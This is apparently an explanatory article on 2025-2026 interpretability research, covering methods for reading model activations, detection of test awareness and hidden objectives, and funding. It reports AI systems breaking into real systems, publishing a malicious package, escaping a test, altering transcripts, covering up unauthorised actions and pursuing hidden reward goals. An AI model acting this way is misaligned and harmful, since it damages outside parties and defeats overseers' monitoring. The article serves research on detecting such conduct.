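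Gao rejected the idea that ambitious research has no way to measure progress, pointing to causal scrubbing and similar tests. He said that every existing method scores zero on the strictest of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones and gradually make them harder.

Gao's evidence of progress was a new type of model that OpenAI had trained with very few connections. In these models, his group could explain behaviours with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The indirect-object circuit, which explains a behaviour of roughly similar complexity, has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in all. But the new models were small, and the group had built them to be easy to understand. Gao acknowledged that the technique could not be scaled up to the leading models. He thought it could be extended to existing models, but he had not yet shown this.

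A commenter doubted, as Hendrycks and Hiscott had, that anyone could keep in mind everything a model has learned. The commenter argued that answering even one question with certainty would require checking that nothing elsewhere in the model changed the answer, and could not see how less certain work would differ from pragmatic interpretability. Another reader replied that simple methods are also limited. If developers use a probe to train or select a model, the model may learn to evade the probe, while a deeper explanation might let them correct the cause of the problem.

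Gao considered Anthropic's attribution graphs another route to full understanding, less rigorous than his own approach but usable on leading models. Anthropic kept developing such methods, then changed its own priorities a year later.

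## 2026: reading internal states in words and Anthropic's new priorities

In May and July 2026, Anthropic published two methods for turning a model's activations into words. A natural language autoencoder describes the activations in a few short paragraphs, and the Jacobian lens produces a ranked list of single words. Both respond to the complaint that a trained researcher has to interpret the output of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs before anyone else can use it. By December, Anthropic's interpretability team had moved its main effort from complete reverse engineering to work with nearer-term uses.

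### From derivatives to a list of words

At the last layer of a transformer, a fixed matrix W_U converts the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers can apply the same matrix to an earlier layer, a shortcut called the logit lens. It works well near the end of the model but less well in earlier layers, because they represent things differently. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses derivatives to correct for this difference.

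A saliency map uses the derivative of one score with respect to the pixels of one image. The Jacobian lens uses the derivatives of the final residual stream with respect to the residual stream at an earlier layer, averaged over many texts. For layer ℓ,

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average covers 1,000 prompts, every position t in them, and every position t′ from t onwards, so it includes effects on words the model might produce much later. The result is one matrix per layer. To read the activations h_ℓ, the researchers skip all the remaining layers and calculate

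scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

where norm is the rescaling the model normally applies before W_U. The tokens with the highest scores are the reading.

On a single prompt, the derivatives mix the model's general tendency to produce a word with effects specific to that prompt. Averaging across prompts removes most of the prompt-specific effects. Suppose a layer had two activations. In three prompts, raising the first by one unit raises the score for "seven" by 2, 1 and 3, an average of 2. Raising the second by one unit changes the score by 3, −3 and 0, an average of 0. The lens vector for "seven" is then (2, 0). If the vector for "eight" is (0.5, 1) and a new prompt produces the activations (1.5, 0.5), then "seven" scores 3 and "eight" scores 1.25, ignoring the rescaling.

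The lens needs no labelled examples, and a single matrix has little capacity to compute an answer on its own. But the basic version can only identify concepts that are single tokens. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and those from the last few layers show the next word of the output instead. In October Anthropic reported that some positions in the text contribute very noisy derivatives, which corrupt the average. An improved version sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and learns how to weight them, which in practice mostly means discarding the bad ones.

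### A small workspace inside the model

Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test, they told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. The copied sentence was normal, but in several layers the top word in the lens was "orange". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Without such instructions, the target words almost never appeared. Telling the model to ignore a subject made the target words appear more often than giving it no instruction, but less often than telling it to think about the subject.

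Only a few lens vectors are strongly active at once. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be built from a small number of these vectors, typically up to 25. The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activations, but it seems to determine most of what the model can report. When asked to think of a sport and name it, Sonnet 4.5 chose soccer. When the researchers swapped the lens vectors for "soccer" and "rugby" and changed nothing else, it answered "Rugby".

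They then asked whether other representations of the same concept would work equally well. To get a concept's full representation, they recorded the activations just before the model answered a request to tell them about it, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split this into a part inside the J-space and a part outside, and scaled both to the same size before making the exchange:

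| What they exchanged | New item among the model's five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% of trials |
| Part of the concept's representation inside the J-space | 59% |
| Part outside the J-space | 5% |

The part inside the J-space carried only 6% to 7% of the representation's variance. When the researchers also stopped the part outside it from re-entering the J-space at later layers, its 5% fell to zero.

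The 88% follows almost directly from the method, since the lens picks out directions by their effect on output words. The low figure for the other part is more informative. A model with its J-space suppressed still wrote fluently and drew many simple inferences but struggled with more complex reasoning that it did not write out. This finding is also more informative than the 88%, because the definition of the lens does not guarantee it. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the method, describes an intervention that disrupted a model's ability to report and reason about Spanish but left its automatic processing of the language intact.

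Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) takes its name from global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work unconsciously, and a thought becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace they can all read. As an example, the paper contrasts a deliberate plan about where to go shopping with the circuits that adjust a person's posture. Gurnee and colleagues claim a resemblance in function and take no position on whether a model experiences anything. They also note that, unlike the brain, a transformer has no obviously separate processors competing for entry and no loops that carry signals back within one pass. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, whose questions led to some changes in the study, write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the study's J-space has "several points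 of close similarity" to the human workspace.

The lens appeals to safety researchers because it picks up things missing from the model's output. During alignment tests it showed words such as "leverage" and "panic", and sometimes "fake" or "fictional". Removing the representations behind "fake" and "fictional" could bring out misbehaviour, much as steering had in Anthropic's earlier tests of Sonnet 4.5. The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, and its behaviour improved even without interruptions. Removing the words this training had put into the J-space, such as "honest" and "integrity", undid most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the J-space affects what the model does as well as what it reports.

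A list of words still leaves a lot to guess. "Fake" might refer to the test, a document in it or a character's excuse.

### How a natural language autoencoder learns to describe activations

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the list with prose. Their method uses two language models, both made from the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activations from one position in a text and writes a description of them. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to produce the original activations. Each training step works as follows:

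1. Researchers take activations h from one layer of the model under study, which stays unchanged.
2. The verbaliser writes a description of h.
3. The reconstructor turns the description into a new list of activations, ĥ.
4. The description earns the reward −|h − ĥ|², so a smaller error means a higher reward. Reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded descriptions more likely.
5. Ordinary training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the same error.

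The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because it outputs discrete words, and the gradient of the error can't pass back through them to its weights. Otherwise the setup resembles a sparse autoencoder, with a paragraph of text in place of the short list of active entries.

The quality score is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructor explains. If always guessing the average activation gives a squared error of 0.5, and the reconstructor's squared error is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 70%. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 60% to 80%.

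Training could not start from plain copies of the model, because a copy has not been trained to take an activation in place of a word and produces nonsense. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read pieces of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Both models were first trained on these summaries, which alone gave a score of 30% to 40%. In some early runs without this step, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstruction score rose.

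Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the method as a member of the Anthropic Fellows Program, which also produced the improved Jacobian lens. But Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar design in 2023, and another researcher, Chalnev, arrived at one independently. The fellowship therefore probably mainly sped up the method's development.

### Why a fluent description may still be false

The reward measures only reconstruction, so a false statement is not penalised if it helps the reconstructor as much as a true one would. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. The name was wrong, but it indicated roughly what kind of text the activations came from. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it could infer something that the activations do not contain and include it in the description as confidently as everything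 else.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to check the descriptions against the texts. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about details, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average, so the reconstruction score doesn't show whether a particular claim is true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstruction improved.

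These checks cover only claims about the text, which anyone can look up. They don't establish that claims about a model's internal state, such as whether it suspects a trick, are equally reliable, and those can't be looked up.

The researchers also worried that the two models might develop a private code, for example one in which the order of the paragraphs carried information. To test this, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

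A more direct test is to change a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes with it. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a man who grabbed a carrot, the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. The edit had the intended effect about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

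In this test, a direction built from the word "mouse" might simply make "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt asked for an odd number, but a line of code in the instructions rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a direction that made odd answers much more common, although the edit contained no instruction about which number to choose. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

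In the most convincing case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply, and in one message they did so before any plausible clue had appeared. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired an English translation of a prompt with a reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

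### Test awareness and hidden aims

The researchers next asked whether the descriptions could show that a model had noticed a test without mentioning it. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the description of any of them referred to a test. Since nobody knows what the model believed, they checked this measure by changing things that should affect the belief. The count was higher in tests than in ordinary use. It rose when they steered the model towards the idea of a test, fell when they steered it away, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

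In 10 of 16 evaluations, the method flagged more than 5% of responses, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a figure of 26% for a well-known set of programming problems and below 1% for ordinary conversations. These figures depend on how many tokens are sampled, so they are not estimates of how often the model believed it was in a test. In a test about blackmail, the model mentioned a test in more responses than the method flagged, because the sampled tokens mostly missed the relevant passage. The figures are more useful for comparing one set of prompts with another.

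Anthropic also repeated its 2025 auditing game with an AI agent as the investigator. In the game, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku secretly pursued high scores from reward models. With a natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data, the agent found the root cause in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% with other interpretability tools. This was an advance on the original game, where every successful team had relied on the training data.

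The failure rate was still at least 85%, and several choices affected it. An autoencoder trained on a later layer described some of the odd behaviours but never mentioned reward models. The researchers had changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which seems fair but favours the tool that produces such evidence. An agent that could search the original pretraining documents found the answer so easily that the autoencoder added nothing.

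The method also takes far more compute than a probe, which needs only one weighted sum per token. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Because of these limits, they treat the descriptions as a source of hypotheses to check by other means.

### Anthropic's new priorities

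On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had for most of its history aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models", by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those interact. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned thinking that a model does not write down and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does some basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of abstraction.

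One reason is that models' written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning in their activations, a monitor that reads only text will miss more of it.

Another reason is that models had done real damage. They had attacked real people's systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions, and Anthropic wanted to understand why and explain it to the public. That often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team also wants to catch misbehaviour during training and to predict how training will affect later models.

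Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, partly out of disappointment with reverse engineering. Lindsey's argument starts from the demand for results. His timescale of 18 months is shorter than the two to five years Google DeepMind's team had in mind, and much shorter than the five to ten years Amodei had given for a reliable scan of a model. Research chosen to produce results that soon is unlikely to aim directly at such a scan.

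Anthropic also needs pre-release audits and incident investigations because it sells access to its models. Commercial and safety reasons favour the same work here, so the update can't show which mattered more.

### What internal evidence added to an investigation

In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. All four began as security exercises in which the instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had given the models access. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

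Throughout, Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation. In July Anthropic largely accepted that the model believed this and called the incidents closer to operational failures. In September it withdrew that interpretation and said it should not have made strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

Several kinds of evidence led to the change:

- *Edited transcripts.* Investigators restarted the model partway through and made it clearer that the internet was real. It became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.
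- *Fresh copies.* Other copies of Mythos 5, shown single results from the incident without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system.
- *Follow-up questions.* The model admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see the answer.
- *Activations.* Interpretability analyses "weakly suggested" that in some cases the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than it.

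The internal evidence was consistent with the other evidence but would not have been enough to support the conclusion alone. Most of the support came from experiments that anyone able to rerun the model could do. Anthropic also looked for a root cause in the model's training but did not find a definitive one.

The stronger argument for reading a model's internal states comes from Anthropic's tests of new monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the fact. Anthropic found that these monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them, like the model, to conclude that everything was simulated. A tool that reads activations might not have that weakness, although the assessment doesn't show that one would have flagged the incident. Other safeguards, including Anthropic's new live monitors, would have caught it.

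Investigators of another incident had no internal evidence. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In the blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) points out that the evaluator METR and Redwood Research worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, and that METR's 91-page report never uses the word "activation". The agents had looked for ways to alter their transcripts, and METR found small alterations in about 7% of those it evaluated. METR could not query the main model involved. Even so, OpenAI said that its monitor of written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its staff more than a day before the break-in. Written reasoning was still useful, and reading it took far fewer resources than reading internal states.

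### Cammarata's case for reading neurons directly

Two months before the priorities update, Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the original goal was more realistic than almost anyone thought. The essay, written for the interpretability start-up Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers can study neurons as they are, without first using a sparse autoencoder to untangle them.

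The essay begins with InceptionV1, the image classifier in which the Clarity team had traced its first circuits. The team had been able to make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements designed to help deep networks learn. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. He blames the uninterpretable neurons on faults in the old architecture, which weak interpretability tools made look worse.

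He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. This is a useful test of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network with too few neurons will represent unrelated features with the same neurons. The small versions instead used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, which larger versions split into several more specific neurons.

Cammarata's alternative explanation of polysemantic neurons is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first detects one pattern and then extends to related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think these patterns were unrelated. On this account, the field's most famous example, a neuron that responded to cats and cars, detects a V shape that both have.

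*Zoom In* also described a car feature spreading into several dog neurons and interpreted this as superposition. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination back out, so nothing was hidden there. He knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

For language models the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata's audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, gave these estimates for neuron "poles", which treat a neuron's positive and negative activations separately:

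| What the pole responds to | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2% to 4% |

In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, and Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron in their one-layer model a score of zero. But the models, tools and standards all differ, so the contrast exaggerates how much any one of them changed. Cammarata says the share of interpretable neurons depends on how much weak activations count and on what counts as a single job. Bricken's team deliberately included weak activations.

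The essay attracted much attention, including from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, during the company's talks with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Researchers disagreed about it. One called it a major moment in scientific history, according to the news summary *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay overstated the field's progress.

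Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are less contradictory than they look, because saying what activates a neuron does not explain how the network computes that activation or how later layers use it. The original work on curve detectors covered all three, but only for a handful of neurons. Cammarata hopes that AI agents will run the necessary experiments in large numbers. The evidence from InceptionV1 seriously challenges superposition as an account of that network, but it does not refute Elhage and colleagues' argument that rare features make overlap worthwhile. Whether large language models use superposition is a separate question.

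### What the competing programmes would count as success

Barez and colleagues distinguish research orientations by their goals, assumptions and trade-offs. Applied to the work of 2026, their six categories show why researchers can accept the same result and disagree about its importance:

| Orientation | What it has to assume | What would count as success | Recent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | A task on present models can stand in for a future safety problem | Doing the task better than simpler methods | Autoencoders in the auditing game |
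| Ambitious | A network breaks down into parts that people can understand | An explanation that accounts for nearly everything the network does | Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 |
| Developmental | The way an ability forms helps to explain it | Explaining or predicting changes during training | Following the "iy" neuron as it grew |
| Interpretability across time | Researchers can trace a behaviour back to its causes | Finding a cause, and changing the behaviour by changing it | The faulty data behind the Russian replies |
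| Introspective | Models can report on their own internal states | Reports that agree with independent tests | Edited descriptions that changed the model's answers |
| Automated | AI systems can do the research, and people can check it | Findings that survive checks by people or other methods | The agent that investigated the altered Haiku |

Many projects fit several rows. A natural language autoencoder is introspective in method, since a modified copy of the model describes the model's activations, but Anthropic judges it by a pragmatic standard. By the ambitious standard it achieves little, because it explains one network that nobody fully understands by using two more. Someone who wants to catch a misbehaving model soon may reasonably accept that, provided the explanations lead to evidence that survives scrutiny.

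The reverse is true of Cammarata's neurons. A network with 99% of its last layer legible would be a large step towards complete understanding, but by the pragmatic standard it has no value until it helps with a task. The introspective approach can also miss things that the ambitious one might find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to put the trigger into words, though other methods can find it in the activations.

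The auditing game could test some of this disagreement. If an agent using only neurons and weights, again without the training data, found the hidden objective in well over 15% of attempts, it would meet the pragmatic standard with the ambitious programme's methods. If it kept failing on a network whose neurons were nearly all labelled, that would suggest that labelling a network's parts is not enough to find its objective.

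## 2025 and 2026: new funders and what they pay for

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy began asking applicants for practical uses of interpretability. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar shift ten months later, and Anthropic's team followed a year after that. In 2025 and 2026 venture capitalists also invested $200 million in a single interpretability company, and the US government named interpretability a research priority. Open Philanthropy, by then called Coefficient Giving, made its largest AI safety grant to an organisation that mainly pursues other kinds of research.

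### What Open Philanthropy asked for in 2025

In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 areas of technical safety research, and more if it received enough good applications. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million, for anything from computing costs to a new organisation. Applicants began with a 300-word summary. Open Philanthropy marked eight areas as favourites and warned that applications in three others would face a high bar.

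Seven of the 21 areas concerned the transparency of models, and an eighth, the estimation of rare misbehaviour, also relied on their internals:

| Area | Status | What applicants had to do, or what would help |
|---|---|---|
| Applications of white-box techniques | Favoured | Compare the strongest internal methods with the strongest methods that use only inputs and outputs |
| Estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internals | Favoured | Preferably check the estimates where ordinary sampling also works |
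| Monitoring activations | Ordinary | Compare probes with strong alternatives, such as a model trained or prompted to classify |
| Finding feature representations | Ordinary | Name the weakness of sparse dictionary learning that the project tackles |
| Toy models | Ordinary | Explain what the small network would teach about larger ones |
| Moving reasoning into readable text | Ordinary | Go further than companies already have reason to |
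| Interpretability benchmarks | Ordinary | Preferably use realistic networks and algorithms |
| More transparent architectures | High bar | Eventually build a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70M and test whether it is easier to interpret |

Open Philanthropy favoured applications of white-box methods, which use a model's weights or activations, because there had been few and because researchers had rarely shown an internal method outperforming a black-box one. For example, its companion guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), cites work by Durmus and colleagues in which steering a model with SAE features to reduce its bias worked no better than a well-written prompt. The guide does not require the internal method to perform better, since a probe that does worse than a simpler monitor can still be useful if the two together do better than the monitor alone. Open Philanthropy also wanted research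 into *why* current methods fail at such tasks.

The other favoured topic is estimating how often a model will do something too rare for ordinary testing to find. Suppose a model does something disastrous on one request in a billion. A million test prompts would have about a 0.1% chance of revealing it, but a model that answers a billion requests a day would do it about once a day. One proposed method, activation extrapolation, models how the activations vary over ordinary inputs and uses this to calculate how often they would produce the bad output. The main alternative, importance sampling, tests more of the inputs likely to cause the behaviour and then adjusts the estimate to account for the extra tests. Importance sampling had done better in a comparison by Wu and Hilton, but Open Philanthropy still preferred work on extrapolation because it might succeed with behaviour too rare for any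 sampling method to find.

The guide calls sparse autoencoders a significant breakthrough, but Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to look beyond them. It was more likely to fund a substantially different method than a small change that improved results on an established metric. In 2021 it had asked for interpretability methods with a plausible path to understanding whole networks, which seemed to rule out ordinary probes, but in 2025 it listed probes as a separate research area.

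Open Philanthropy said it set a high bar for proposals on transparent architectures because the topic had exerted "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and because its own staff might lack the expertise to recognise a good proposal. It also said that its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew, so the marks are a poor guide to which topics matter most. Meanwhile, OpenAI used its own money to train models with very few connections, which are a type of transparent architecture. Leo Gao later presented these models as evidence for the ambitious programme.

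### Did the funder lead the laboratories?

The dates might suggest that it did. The request appeared a month before Google DeepMind published disappointing results from its comparison of SAEs with simple probes, and well before *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and the new priorities that Lindsey announced at Anthropic.

But the March comparison involved several datasets and newly trained SAEs, so Google DeepMind's researchers had almost certainly started it before the request appeared. Neither company needed Open Philanthropy's money, and both teams attributed their decisions to their own results and to changes in AI models. Open Philanthropy had also based its request on published research that pointed the same way, so the funder and both teams were most likely responding to the same evidence.

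The funder and the researchers also partly overlapped. Open Philanthropy drew up its list with technical advisers. The guide cites interpretability research by Jake Mendel, and Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) names him as one of the organization's grantmakers. When a researcher joins a funder, a change in the funder's priorities partly reflects what researchers now think.

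University groups and non-profits had more reason to adapt. From February 2025, a proposal for another SAE variant was less likely to be funded than a proposal to test SAEs against prompting. Funding could plausibly have changed research in this way, but measuring the effect would require comparing what applicants proposed with what they would otherwise have done. Open Philanthropy described the request as partly an experiment to learn about demand for funding, and it did not require applicants to provide that comparison.

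### Government priorities and a philanthropic pilot

Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, focused more narrowly on deceptive behaviour in AI models. Its 2026 interpretability pilot offered $300,000 to $1 million per project, which could support a small university group for a year or more. The number of projects it went on to fund cannot be inferred from this range, but ten awards would total $3 million to $10 million. That would be comparable to all publicly recorded philanthropic grants made specifically for interpretability between 2021 and 2024.

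The US government's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, recommended investing in interpretability, AI control and robustness. It proposed a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in collaboration with the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the National Science Foundation. It also recommended making interpretability a priority in the next national plan for AI research, but set no budget for either proposal.

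The plan's reason was that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence, national security and other work where lives are at stake. A military buyer wants to know when a system will fail at its assigned task, whereas a safety auditor wants to know whether a system that performs well has hidden aims. Some methods would serve both purposes, but a programme designed for military buyers could do little to detect hidden aims.

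The clearest example of US government spending on interpretability is still the $9 million that the National Science Foundation gave Northeastern University in 2024 for its shared research platform. That grant predates the American plan, so it doesn't show what came of the plan's promises. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute ran the £30 million Alignment Project, which funded alignment research in general.

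### Goodfire's investors and customers

Goodfire, the company that published Cammarata's essay on readable neurons, raised $50 million in 2025. *Announcing our $50M Series A* described its team as leading interpretability researchers and experienced start-up staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In February 2026, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. B Capital led that round, which also included Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, whose foundation was offering grants for interpretability research.

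The two rounds add up to more than 30 times the roughly $6.3 million in dedicated philanthropic grants from 2021 to 2024. But the company has to pay for engineering, sales and computing as well as research, and its investors, unlike grantmakers, expect to get their money back.

Anthropic also backs Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. This fits Amodei's statement in April 2025 that Anthropic was investing in interpretability start-ups. Anthropic is not among the named investors in Goodfire's February round, but the list is incomplete. A shareholding gives Anthropic a financial interest in Goodfire's success, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has any say in what Goodfire studies.

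Goodfire's first product, Ember, let customers inspect and steer the features inside language models. By 2026 the company said it aimed to understand AI, learn from it and design it. These aims resemble the routes to safety that Olah proposed in 2019. Olah accepted that using an understanding of networks to design them would also make AI more powerful. This appeals to investors because customers will pay for a more capable or reliable model.

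Customers could also change which questions interpretability companies study. A mortgage lender, for example, has a particular decision to explain and a regulator to satisfy. A search for hidden aims in a model lacks such a starting point, and may have no customer if it finds nothing. A company short of staff would therefore have reason to take the lender's project first.

The published record does not show Goodfire narrowing its research in this way. Cammarata's essay addressed a basic question and offered no immediate product. A summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) calls its most hopeful version highly speculative. In February 2026 Goodfire also published a guide that other researchers could use to collect activations from a trillion-parameter model. Both publications also advertise the company's skills, so they are not evidence of how it would choose between a profitable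 project and an important unprofitable one.

### OpenAI as possible buyer and as client

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's leaders spoke several times with Goodfire while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The Information reported that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, and that the talks also covered a possible partnership. The talks were unfinished, so the reported price does not count as spending on interpretability, but it does suggest that serious incidents can create commercial demand for explanations of a model's behaviour. Anthropic's team also gave the need for such explanations as a reason for its new priorities.

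On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside assessors, alongside Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. The four work in a secure environment inside OpenAI, and agree the scope of their questions with the company. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

This gives Goodfire access to a leading company's models that few outside interpretability researchers have ever had. It also creates two conflicts of interest. Goodfire is assessing OpenAI, which recently considered buying it, so Goodfire's owners could lose a great deal if the assessment offends OpenAI. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, also backs Goodfire and might gain from a damaging report. OpenAI has rules on disclosing conflicts, cooling-off periods and settling disputes. These rules make conflicts visible and can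 limit them, but they don't remove the shareholders' interests.

An acquisition would have made Goodfire's researchers OpenAI employees, with better access but no independence. That would have ended the second conflict and made the first one complete. Very few firms can read activations, so policymakers who want outside checks on AI companies have a reason to care who owns those firms.

### The grant to Resolution

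Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a non-profit founded in 2026 by researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus. The grant totals $160 million, four times what Open Philanthropy had planned to spend on all 21 areas in 2025. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is certain and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. A small part is for grants to others. The process took six weeks from the first conversation.

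Resolution wants principled reasons to expect that a model that behaves well under observation will also behave well elsewhere. Its two main approaches are theory and automation. Part of the theory work studies when a method such as debate between models would make unsafe behaviour tolerably rare, given enough training and data. Resolution hopes to prove such guarantees under stated assumptions, but not for actual neural networks. Another part, singular learning theory, treats a network's errors as a landscape over all possible settings of its weights and studies how the landscape's shape affects the solutions that training finds.

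This work overlaps with interpretability. Researchers who study how structure forms during training would recognise much of what Timaeus does, and Resolution is also interested in what models know and in estimating rare behaviour. But under Resolution's central argument, developers could have some confidence in a finished model without anyone reading its activations, if a theorem about training held closely enough in practice.

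The second bet is that AI can now do much of this research. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how Resolution's agents translated the proof of a theorem important to singular learning theory into about 600,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. One researcher worked out a 112-page plan with AI agents, and another agent directed the work. It took about a week and cost an estimated $135,000 in AI model fees. The $108 million that Resolution is certain to have would pay for about 800 projects of that size.

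Resolution accepts that checking a proof is easier to automate than choosing which theorem would make AI safer. It expects its theories to remain simplified, wants experiments as a second check, and isn't confident that automation will work in time. Both of its bets could fail. Coefficient Giving was still willing to fund an attempt at high confidence that was unlikely to succeed, while the two best-known interpretability teams were moving towards nearer goals. A general refusal by funders to support ambitious theory therefore doesn't explain why those teams changed.

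### Which totals can be trusted?

In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. These commitments are sometimes paid over several years, so they do not equal what grantees spent in a given year. Coefficient Giving does not give a separate figure for interpretability.

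Other totals circulate without a clear method. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* puts the funder's AI safety spending for 2024 at about $50 million, less than a third of the funder's own figure, and says that 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks. That percentage matches the earlier analysis by grant title, whose total was $28 million. If the wiki took the percentage from that analysis, it applied a share of $28 million to a total of about $50 million.

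Interpretability's share of funding depends heavily on which total is used. The three interpretability grants listed for 2024 come to $2.8 million, which is 10% of $28 million but under 2% of $168 million. The larger total includes security and training, so the second percentage isn't a fair measure of interpretability's share of research either. Company budgets are also mostly secret, so any figure for the world's annual spending on interpretability isn't reliable unless it comes with a list of the grants and companies included and the rule for counting mixed projects.

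Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this projection depends on OpenAI and Anthropic selling shares to the public. The $40 billion covers all causes, and nobody has promised any of it to interpretability.

### Effects on the questions researchers ask

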